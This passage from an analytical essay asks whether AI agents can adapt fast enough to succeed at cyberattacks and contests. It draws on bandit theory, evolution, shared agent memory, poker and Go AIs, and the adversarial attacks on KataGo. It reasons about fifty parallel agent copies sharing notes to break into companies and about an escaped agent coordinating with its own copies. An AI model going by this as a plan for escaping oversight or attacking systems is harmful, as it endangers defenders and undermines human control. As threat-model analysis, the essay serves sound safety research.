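A batch delays some results more than others. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) studied delay more directly in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, by letting the player continue before earlier results arrive. They found that how much delay hurts the player's performance depends on whether the odds stay the same.

When a machine's levers have fixed odds, a result is equally informative whenever it arrives. Joulani and colleagues' method keeps a separate queue of results for each lever. An ordinary learning method chooses a lever and takes the next result from that lever's queue, as if there were no delay. If the queue is empty, the player keeps pulling that lever until a result arrives. On the machine with levers that pay 75% and 25% of the time, if each result arrives 99 pulls late, this adds at most 99 pulls of the worse lever, each costing half a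 coin on average. The delay therefore costs at most about 50 coins, whether the game lasts a thousand pulls or a billion.

If the outcomes may follow any pattern at all, including one that an opponent chose to mislead the player, old results can't simply stand in for new ones. The method for this case uses 100 separate players who take turns, so each has seen the result of its last pull before it pulls again. But each player learns from only a hundredth of the pulls. If the regret of one player without delay is √*n* after *n* pulls, the regret of the whole group is

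100 · √(*n*/100) = 10 · √*n*

The delay has multiplied the regret by ten. Over a million pulls that means 10,000 coins instead of 1,000, and the difference keeps growing.

Joulani and colleagues' figures are guarantees for particular methods, so a better method might lose less. They proved that the multiplied loss is unavoidable only for the case where the player also sees the reward every other choice would have brought, although they believed the same pattern holds in general. With that caveat, the contrast is important for premise 4. Many agents facing a stable type of target lose roughly four months' worth of losses to a four-month retraining delay, but if the target may respond to what the agents do, the delay can hurt them repeatedly.

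### Conditions that keep changing

Payoffs that change by a limited amount are a middle case between fixed odds and an arbitrary opponent. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) sets the limit with a "variation budget", *V*. The budget covers the largest change in any lever's average payoff from each pull to the next, added up over the whole game. A budget of 1 allows a lever to go from never paying to always paying, either in one jump or in a hundred steps of 0.01.

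They compared the player with an oracle that knows the best lever at every moment. With *K* levers, every possible strategy has a worst-case regret of at least

*C* · (*KV*)^(1/3) · *T*^(2/3)

where *C* is a constant. Dividing by *T* gives the average loss per pull, which is proportional to (*KV*/*T*)^(1/3). Since *V*/*T* is the average speed of change, the world has to change eight times more slowly to halve this loss. If the total amount of change keeps growing in proportion to time, the average loss never shrinks toward zero.

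This limit applies even to a player who updates after every pull, so it restricts within-task learning as well as retraining. The proof divides the game into blocks, and in each block one lever chosen at random is slightly better than the rest. The paper's example has 64 pulls in four blocks of 16, and the good lever pays 75% of the time while the others pay 50%. Nothing learned in one block helps in the next, and if the good lever's advantage is small enough for the length of the block, no player can reliably find it before it changes. A target that changes too fast for retraining may therefore also change too fast for anyone to learn in time, including a human attacker.

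Besbes and colleagues describe the player's problem as a tension between remembering and forgetting. If the player relies on only a few recent results, the estimate is noisy, but a longer record includes results from conditions that no longer exist. Developers face the same tradeoff when they decide how much old data to include in a new model's training.

The method of forgetting seems to matter less than one might expect. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, analyzed three: clearing the record at regular intervals, using only a recent window of results, and gradually giving old results less weight. All three achieve the lowest possible order of worst-case regret, so starting afresh on a fixed schedule is not a great handicap in itself. But their player learns from every pull between resets, whereas a fleet without shared notes has to wait for the next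 version.

Old lessons can also become outdated without anyone noticing, because a lever that used to be bad may improve while nobody is pulling it. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the player must keep checking neglected levers even when payoffs have so little randomness that a few pulls are enough to estimate a lever. This checking would take a single agent on a single task a lot of effort. A developer with thousands of copies of the agent could have a few of them try methods that used to fail and include the results in the next round of training.

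### Why some animals evolved to learn

Biologists ask a similar question about animals: when should evolution favor learning over a fixed response? Evolution changes inherited behavior slowly and across a whole population, much as retraining changes a fleet, while learning changes one animal's behavior within its life. The answer isn't obvious, because an animal makes mistakes while it learns.

*On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarizes an influential 1991 argument by the biologist David Stephens that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. If the same berry is poisonous for a thousand generations, an inborn dislike of it works as well as learning and spares each animal the risk of eating it. If a different berry is poisonous in each generation, an animal that can learn from one bad meal does better. If the poisonous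 berry changes at random every day, an animal can't use a bad meal to predict which berry to avoid the next day. Bergman and Feldman add that an animal can learn to predict its surroundings only if the signals it receives have some regularity.

If a model version is like a generation and a task is like a lifetime, learning within a task matters most when the target is unlike anything that existed before the model's release but stays the same throughout the task. The unfamiliar industrial control system is a good example, because message 17 will close the third valve tomorrow just as it does today.

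Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to when learning evolves. They also say that different models mean different things by "change" and that direct tests are difficult, partly because comparisons between species depend on unknowable facts about the evolutionary past. The comparison with AI is further weakened because evolution can act only on which animals survive and reproduce, whereas a developer can read the record of a failure, work out the cause and write training tasks about it. Retraining could therefore deal with changes too fast for anything like evolution.

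### Domains that nobody can replay

All of this assumes that the developer has something to train on. Patel argues in a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that a lack of training material will be the main obstacle for many skills. He thinks a computer must be able to verify success in a domain, and the domain must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time.

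Programming is grindable because a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and set an agent to work on each. Comparing the attempts during training can reveal which actions led to success. Ordering something from a website is just as easy to verify, but Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand agents practicing on its checkout page. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason AI improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding or mathematics. He mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of context that video takes up, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The slow progress is therefore only suggestive evidence for his theory.

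He accepts that developers can get around the problem for computer use by building clones of programs such as Gmail and Slack. This took a lot of human labor when he wrote, but he expects it to become much easier once AI can write accurate clones. He sees no such remedy for starting a company, winning a court case, trading profitably or helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can run the same election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered. Because models learn so slowly in training, a handful of results won't be enough.

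A simple calculation supports him. Suppose one campaign strategy wins 60% of the time and another 50%. An ordinary statistical test needs nearly 400 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody can run 400 presidential campaigns, but a large country holds hundreds of legislative races at each election, and thousands of local ones. A developer whose models advised many of these campaigns could collect enough data to be useful in a few years. But the races would all be different, so the data would help only with lessons that carry over from one race to another.

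Customer use is another possible source of training data. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users. He considers it wasteful that the models learn so little from this work, since it shows what organizations need and where the models fail. Cursor already trains on such data, but its users react quickly. Where the outcome takes a year, *L* must be more than a year however fast the training is, because the data aren't complete until the outcome is known.

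Patel's test divides dangerous activities differently from jobs. Much of the work of breaking into a computer network is as replayable as programming, because an attacker or developer can install the same operating system, database or mail server a thousand times and attack every copy. Success is also easy to verify by checking whether the agent reached the protected file. The layout of a particular company's network is harder to copy without already having access to it, and the behavior of its security staff is harder still. A simulator can include a program that blocks suspicious accounts, but it can only approximate how an engineer will respond when she notices something odd.

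## Repeated attempts and shared notes

Even if an engineer catches an agent, what it found may still help other copies of it. An attacker can start fifty copies, and whatever one finds can reach the others as text within seconds, with no change to the weights. A human operator can also redirect them. Both ways of adapting are much faster than retraining, and none of the four premises covers them.

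### Fifty tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An agent that fails 19 times out of 20 will therefore probably succeed at least once in fifty attempts, even if none of its copies learns anything. Fourteen attempts are enough for slightly better than even odds.

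Real tries are rarely independent, however. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its tries against one company in ten and never succeeds against the other nine. Its average success rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success in fifty tries against a randomly chosen company is only about 10%, because more tries don't help against the other nine.

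In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), 16 copies of an agent tried to fix a database query that sorts loans into two categories and counts them. All 16 failed. The agent's average success rate on tasks with this database was 28.5%, so if every task were equally hard and the copies failed independently, all 16 would fail about once in 200 times. The one copy that the paper describes in detail got the right counts but listed them in the wrong order. The instructions hadn't specified an order, so this was partly a grading problem, but more copies that used the same order wouldn't have helped. An operator could make copies less likely to make the same mistake by giving them different instructions or using models from several developers.

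A failed try can also alert the defender. If each failure has a probability *q* of making the defender close the way in for good, the chance of ever succeeding, however many tries the attacker makes, is

*p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

For *p* = 0.05, this is 34% if one failure in ten raises the alarm, and about 10% if half of them do. The attacker could make all fifty attempts at once, before the defender can react, but then no copy could learn from another, and fifty simultaneous attempts are easy to notice. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can try fifty different ones instead. Some targets, such as a device that erases itself after a wrong password, allow only one attempt, so the chance stays at 5% however many copies are available.

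### What a note adds

The ten-junction path from the previous section shows how much sharing can matter. If every wrong turn is fatal and fifty copies can't communicate, there is only about a 5% chance that any of them reaches the goal. If each copy is told where the earlier ones failed, at least one of the first eleven is certain to reach it. Retraining could use the same failures, but the next copy would have to wait for a new model to be trained instead of receiving a one-line message.

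Agents have had this ability since at least 2023, when *CLIN* described one that kept a text memory of its experience in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. The agent improved over repeated trials without any change to its weights, and scored 23 points higher than an earlier method in which the agent writes reflections on its failures. The memory also raised its first-try score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks. Agents can also share findings while they work, as OpenAI's agents did by exchanging messages when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

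### Context compared with weight updates

Mirtaheri and colleagues published the most direct comparison of a shared record with rapid changes to the weights in November 2026. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, 109 tasks in four environments. Tasks in the same environment had much in common, so experience with one could help with the next.

The agent worked through each environment's tasks in five random orders. For each task, 16 copies with the same context and weights made parallel attempts, and only these attempts counted toward the score. Afterward, the system could add one of the attempts to the context of all later copies, update the weights, or do both. The system learned only from the agent's own attempts and the environment's feedback, such as how many software tests a solution passed, without help from a stronger model.

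The four context methods replayed earlier attempts in full. They differed in whether they included failed attempts and in whether they dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones when the context filled up. Both weight-update methods trained a small adapter. One was GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Singh and colleagues used. The other, self-distillation, trained the model to respond as it would if it had also seen a successful attempt or feedback on its failure. These six methods and the eight pairings of a context method with a weight update make 14 mechanisms. The table shows mean success across the four environments for each mechanism and for the baseline with no learning.

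| Earlier attempts in the context | Fixed weights | Self-distillation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Newest, including failures | 46.3% | 44.9% | 47.4% |
| Newest successes | 47.9% | 49.0% | 50.3% |
| Earliest, including failures | 43.5% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Earliest successes | 49.4% | 48.2% | 51.6% |

The best context method raised success from 28.8% to 49.4% without changing the weights. GRPO alone reached 37.0%, less than any context method, and self-distillation alone did slightly worse than no learning. Combining GRPO with the best context method gave the highest success rate, 51.6%. This extra gain of 2.2 points is less certain than the gain from context, because adding GRPO improved results in only 13 or 14 of 20 paired comparisons. GRPO helped more when the context held the earliest attempts, including failures, adding 6.3 points and improving results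 in all 20 comparisons.

The benefit also varied between environments. In the next table, "context" means the method that kept the earliest successes.

| Environment | Tasks | No learning | Context | GRPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in a software library | 22 | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| Managing files in simulated apps | 21 | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory | 22 | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
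| Correcting queries to a financial database | 44 | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |

A record of earlier attempts can help where repetition doesn't, as one bug in the software library shows. All 16 copies failed to fix the bug without learning, and all 16 also failed with self-distillation alone. At least one copy succeeded with GRPO training alone. With earlier attempts at other bugs in the context, 8 of the 16 succeeded.

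The record also led agents to take shortcuts. They spent less time searching code and documentation, which usually helped, but on the database they increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. In another task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. One copy with earlier attempts in its context asked each roommate for $31.25, the correct share of a $125 bill, and submitted without checking. A copy that also had GRPO training asked for the correct $29.75 and checked its requests before submitting. GRPO increased such checks in all four environments, though Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the checks caused the better results.

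The experiments used one small model and short series of tasks, so the advantage of context may be larger or smaller for frontier models. Notes also don't always beat weight updates. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that weight updates during use worked better than learning from context on an adversarial instruction-following task.

### Separating learning from prior ability

A high score after many tasks doesn't show that an agent learned, because it may have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, address this by running the same system twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start on every problem. They measure the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

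gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In one of the benchmark's six domains, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Each correct answer earns up to one point, and the agent loses credit for making more exploratory queries. The designers renamed columns and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods, so a model couldn't know the layout from training. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 8.2 without its history and 22.1 with it, which is 44% of the possible improvement.

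Averaged over all six domains, the best gain was only 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to keep a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% from its full history at a cost of about $18 per run, but only 8.6% from ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, at a cost of about $63. Asawa and colleagues conclude that specialized memory systems generally did worse than keeping the full history in the context.

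Selective notes did worse than full histories in these tests, which is a disadvantage for a large group of agents. One agent can often keep its full history in context, but the histories of fifty agents may not fit in one context, so the group would have to rely on selective notes. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may write better notes.

As a different control, *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares series of tasks arranged so that later ones can reuse parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures with ordinary series that offer no such guarantee. If an agent improves mainly when there is something to reuse, its progress probably comes from reuse rather than general skill. The tests cover coding, online research and reasoning about language. On the arranged series, agents with different memory designs differed clearly in how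 well they learned new things, but on the ordinary series they hardly differed. On ordinary series and on tasks set aside for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

*ContinualSkillBench* has five domains with 100 linked subtasks each. Working through the subtasks in order generally helped, but here too the benefit varied widely by model and domain. Shared notes are therefore most likely to help when agents' tasks overlap, as in fifty attacks on companies that use the same mail server.

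### How notes mislead

A note can become false without anyone noticing. Halfway through the database questions, Asawa and colleagues added a column with new electronics prices but left the old column in place. An agent that follows its earlier notes gets no error message, because the old query still runs and returns an outdated price. This problem is harder to notice than an expired password, which fails when the agent tries it.

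One model also did worse at poker when it kept notes. Over 120 hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) when it played each hand without any history, 340 when it kept the full record, and only 115 when it kept a notepad. Access to history therefore doesn't explain the drop. The opponent's style changed four times, so notes about one style may have led the model to misplay against the next, though Asawa and colleagues don't establish the cause.

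Agents can also learn too much from the latest result or too little from older ones. In a sales forecasting task, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of 16% a year, reaching 580. Another agent had to estimate survival rates for 36 groups of patients. Its notes contained relevant evidence from earlier studies, but it dismissed 28 of the groups as irrelevant to the current study and gave them all the same three numbers.

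A correct note can still do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found that instructions a code-repair agent learned on one family of tasks could hurt its work on others. Showing the agent only the instructions from the same family raised its average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a further test with 27 pairs of task series, a single memory for all tasks did slightly worse than never updating the memory. Cheng and colleagues also tested each proposed instruction before storing it, and saw no harmful instruction pass the tests.

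Moving experience out of the weights doesn't solve the problem of forgetting. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that it only seems to avoid the conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones. Old and new experience compete for the limited space in the context.

Bad notes also reduce the benefit of having a group of agents make many attempts. If one copy wrongly reports that a server is secure, the other 49 may all skip it, when one of them might otherwise have found a way in by chance. A group can protect itself by having several copies test important claims, or by letting some copies work without the shared notes, but both reduce the time it saves by sharing.

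### The human operator

A person watching an agent can also tell it what it failed to learn. For example, an agent may keep trying to run a program that the target computer no longer has. An attentive operator can point this out in a single sentence, and the agent can act on it in its next turn, so the correction may take only a few minutes.

The sentence doesn't need to contain a solution. In tests by Singh and colleagues, telling agents what had changed was enough to recover most of the lost success. An operator may not know what has changed, but an experienced one can often work it out from the agent's failed commands. If Byrnes is right that a model with fixed weights can't form truly new concepts, the operator can sometimes form them instead, by studying an unfamiliar system for a week and giving the agent a procedure to follow. The attack could then succeed even though Premise 3 would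 still be true of the agent.

One person can't watch many agents closely. If an operator checks *N* agents in turn and spends *s* minutes on each, the operator sees a failure *N* · *s* / 2 minutes after it happens, on average. At three minutes per agent, that delay is half an hour with 20 agents and 25 hours with 1,000. Agents could shorten it by reporting their own difficulties, but an agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Cursor's developers expected people to check on background agents only every few hours, so a response within minutes requires unusually close supervision.

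There is little direct evidence on how much operators help. The benchmark in *MetaClaw* simulates 44 workdays in which workplace rules change in response to user feedback. In one part, the agent sees how its previous answer scored before it tries the next question. Because the benchmark supplies this feedback automatically, it can test whether an agent uses a correction, but not whether a busy person would notice the failure and explain it well.

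An agent also has an operator's help only when a person wants its activity to succeed. A criminal who uses an agent to attack a company can correct the agent's mistakes, but an agent that escapes its developer's control would have to rely on its own notes and other copies of itself unless it could persuade someone to help.

### Premise 4 and the middle speeds

Premise 4, that retraining comes too late, can be true while the skeptical conclusion is false, because retraining isn't the only source of outside lessons. If *s* now stands for what other copies, saved notes and operators contribute before the opportunity closes, the earlier condition for failure becomes

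*w* + *r* + *s* < *n*

The argument therefore holds only if *s* is also small. It was not small in the experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, where a shared record of related tasks raised success by about 21 points with the weights fixed. Even if *s* is zero, an attacker with fifty independent tries can tolerate an agent that usually fails. Slow retraining offers little protection against activities that an attacker can repeat on similar targets.

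The protection is greater when the target changes quickly. The previous section's formula, 1 − *L*/*P*, also gives the share of time that a note or correction is up to date. If a defender changes the relevant settings every hour, a note that takes five minutes to reach the other copies is up to date 92% of the time, and an operator's correction that takes half an hour is up to date 50% of the time. A model that arrives after 60 days is never up to date. If the defender changes the settings every five minutes, the note is useless too, and each copy can rely only on what it learns during its own attempt.

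## Opponents who learn during the contest

An opponent who watches what the agent does, looks for a weakness and uses it is more difficult than a defender who changes the settings on a schedule. In some contests, however, a player can do well against any opponent without learning anything about them. Facing an opponent who learns therefore doesn't by itself establish premise 2, that success requires learning during the task.

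### Play that no opponent can exploit

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. A player who chooses each move at random with equal probability will, on average, win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie a third, whatever the opponent does. The player's average score is therefore zero, even against someone who has studied their play for years.

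This is an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the best worst-case result against any opponent. If *u*(σ, τ) is the average score of strategy σ against strategy τ, the guaranteed result is

*v* = max over σ of min over τ of *u*(σ, τ)

The value of the game is *v*, which is zero for rock-paper-scissors. A strategy's exploitability is the amount by which its worst case falls short of *v*. Random play has an exploitability of zero. Always playing paper has an exploitability of one, because an opponent who notices can play scissors every time.

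Random play averages zero points a round even against a weak opponent. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 points a round. A player can compromise by playing at random in 80% of rounds and paper in the rest, which earns an average of 0.05 points a round against this opponent and risks an average loss of at most 0.2 a round against a better one.

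Whether an equilibrium strategy is good enough depends on the value of the game. If a guard can watch only one of ten doors, a burglar who picks a door at random gets in 90% of the time, however much the guard knows about burglars, so Premise 2 is false in this case. If the guard can watch nine doors, a random choice works only 10% of the time, and the burglar needs to learn something about the guard's habits to do better.

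### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium strategy for most complicated contests, but an approximation can beat the best human players. Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over 20 days in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus won by an average of 0.147 of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the program's final lead as $1,766,250 in chips, or about $14.70 per hand.

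The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to work through in advance. Libratus divided the work into three parts:

1. Before the match, it played a simplified game against itself, treating similar hands and bets as identical. This produced an approximate equilibrium strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint.
2. During each hand, usually from the third round of betting, it computed a more detailed strategy for the situation on the table. If a professional made a bet of an unusual size, it computed a response to that exact bet.
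3. Each night, it looked for bet sizes that the professionals had often used in the first round of betting and that the blueprint covered poorly. It computed responses to them and added those that were ready by morning.

Libratus therefore adapted at two speeds, but it learned almost nothing about its opponents as individuals. Brown and Sandholm mostly avoided exploiting the professionals' mistakes, because a program that does this can become exploitable itself. Their experiments with smaller poker games show the danger. In one, a worst-case opponent could gain 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a blueprint alone. When the program searched during the hand on the assumption that the opponent was following the blueprint, that gain rose to 397. With a safer search that didn't rely on the assumption, it fell to 10. The risky search did better than the safe one in another small game,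 but a player can't count on that against someone looking for weaknesses.

The overnight repairs worked like very fast retraining, with a latency of about a day. The professionals exposed gaps in the blueprint by betting in ways it didn't cover, and Libratus filled some of them before the next session. Each repair brought the strategy closer to equilibrium, so the repairs were useful against every opponent. The match doesn't show how much they contributed, since the professionals never played a version without them. Poker is unusually well suited to this method because Libratus could compute a good response from the rules alone, whereas most agents would have to try responses and see what happens.

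### Thousands of games against the public

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, learned by playing against copies of itself. In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against it for four days. In its announcement, OpenAI said that an earlier bot for one-on-one games was vulnerable to clever strategies, and that the company didn't know how vulnerable Five was to them.

OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a 99.4% win rate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). GamesBeat reported that the first human win came after 459 games. Player.One counted 22 teams with at least one win. One team won ten games, and three others won three in a row.

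If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, a team would win any given three games in a row about once in five million tries. Some teams could evidently beat Five repeatedly. The win counts don't show whether these teams had found a weakness or were much better than the others. Either way, Five was much more likely to lose to a few opponents than its nearly perfect average record suggested.

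AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, has a similar record. The Polish professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost five games to it in December 2018 but won a live game the following month. He repeatedly flew a few units into its base, and it kept turning its army around to deal with them. But the live game used a different version of AlphaStar, with a more restricted view of the map, so his win doesn't by itself show that he had learned to beat the December version. Players later found that AlphaStar was also vulnerable to unusual strategies.

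### How attackers beat KataGo

The best evidence for the skeptic comes from Go. KataGo is a freely available program that plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. An idealized form of this training leads to an equilibrium strategy, so one might expect KataGo to have few serious weaknesses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from the results. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the next move, but it had no access to the weights.

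The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker led KataGo into positions where KataGo passed while behind on points, and then passed as well. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played after that change.

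The researchers trained another attacker against this repaired version and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Searching longer protected KataGo only partly. The ring attack won 97% of games when KataGo made 4,096 "visits" (steps of looking ahead) per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo made ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker played ordinary Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it.

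### Why people could copy the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the ring attack by studying records of the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people then used the attack against several other Go programs.

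People could copy the strategy because it didn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. KataGo misjudged large rings of stones in general, so a person only had to understand the idea and adjust it to the position. KataGo also carried nothing over from one game to the next, so the same idea kept working. The weakness was very hard to find, though. People had used KataGo since 2019, and no one is known to have exploited it before a computer found it.

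### What happened when KataGo retrained

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 the attacker lost all 50 games in one test. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the contest for another year. Separately, they had an attacker and a copy of KataGo take turns training against each other for nine rounds.

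| Version of KataGo | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Ring attack after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack after more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring attack after more training | 65,536 | 56% |
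| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. The separately trained attacker in the last two rows used a ring, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim.

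Retraining made KataGo safer. After nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against, and new attackers did much worse when KataGo searched for longer. But it learned to handle only particular kinds of ring and still misjudged others. To a human player, the different rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, and a novice can learn the defense from a short explanation. Byrnes argues that new concepts require new weights. KataGo received new weights several times and still seems to have lacked the general concept.

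Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's type of network caused the problem. They built a strong Go program on a transformer instead, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games.

These results support premise 4 better than anything in the earlier sections, because even a successful update left KataGo open to the next attack. But unlike a language-model agent, KataGo can't read a warning or take notes, so it can't use the short explanation that protects a novice. A language model could read the explanation, though it might fail to apply it during a game. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defense could update the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it, but they didn't test one.

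The attacks also took a lot of computation to develop. Training the original ring attacker took more than 2,200 processor-days, and in the nine-round series the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power as the defending side. The weakness would have been much harder to discover for an opponent without a copy of the program to practice on.

### Do language models adjust to an opponent?

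A language model has the record of the match in its context, so it could in principle notice an opponent's habits and respond to them. Early results were poor. *Position* (2024), a paper on how to test models' understanding of other agents, describes open models that played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always chose rock. The models could soon predict the next rock, but they kept choosing all three moves about equally often. This was safe, but they could have won far more rounds by playing paper.

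Newer models do much better. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games against 15 bots, and compared them with 411 people who had played the same bots. Some bots followed a simple rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to counter them. Random play would have won a third of the rounds. The frontier models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, won more often than people and could beat more complex bots.

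The researchers also had a computer search for short programs that predict each player's choices. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best one for people did. That program describes Gemini's behavior and may not match how Gemini makes its choices. The researchers worked for Google, which makes Gemini.

Models can also detect when an opponent changes strategy. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) switched the opponent's strategy in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The models detected the switch within a few rounds and changed their own play.

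All the rock-paper-scissors bots had patterns that a careful player could fully exploit. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used harder opponents in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point for choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise. One opponent modeled how the player was learning about it and used that model to predict the player's choices. Against this opponent, the open model Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 13.0 points per 50-round match as the seeker and 16.1 as the hider. The much smaller 3B version lost less, but both did worse than they would have by tossing a coin, which earns zero on average against any opponent.

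Training helped more against some opponents than others. After reinforcement learning, one model earned 38.3 points as the seeker and 33.4 as the hider against a simple program that repeated its winning moves and changed its losing ones. The model roughly broke even against the harder program. It lost 8.6 points as the seeker and 17.5 as the hider against GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 was exploiting some regularity in the model's play.

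When Xie and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 records of earlier matches and asked what its opponent expected it to do, its answers were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. When they gave it the opponent's true expectation, it made the best choice 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. Like the agents in Singh and colleagues' altered terminals, it could use the missing information much more easily than it could find it. This part of the study covered only 54 decisions from six matches, and newer models may do better.

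How an agent predicts its opponent can also delay adaptation. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation, has a language model imitate the opponent from records of earlier rounds. It avoids repeated fine-tuning, which it describes as too slow and data-intensive for this purpose. But the imitation reflects the opponent's average behavior so far, as if that behavior never changed. An opponent who knows this can exploit it by establishing a pattern and then breaking it. For example, if an opponent plays rock for 50 rounds and then switches permanently to scissors, a simple average will still favor rock until round 100.

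### When models try to be unpredictable

An agent that can't read its opponent could fall back on an equilibrium strategy, but this often means choosing at random in the right proportions. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that models can work out the right proportions by reasoning and then fail to follow them. In one of its games, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins $1.50 if both choose heads and $1 if both choose tails. If the choices differ, the first player loses $1.50 after choosing heads and $1 after choosing tails. The first player's safest strategy is to choose heads with a probability of *p* that makes the opponent's two choices equally good:

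1.5*p* − (1 − *p*) = −1.5*p* + (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.4 and an average result of zero. A model that calculates this and then always chooses heads can lose $1.50 a round to an opponent who notices.

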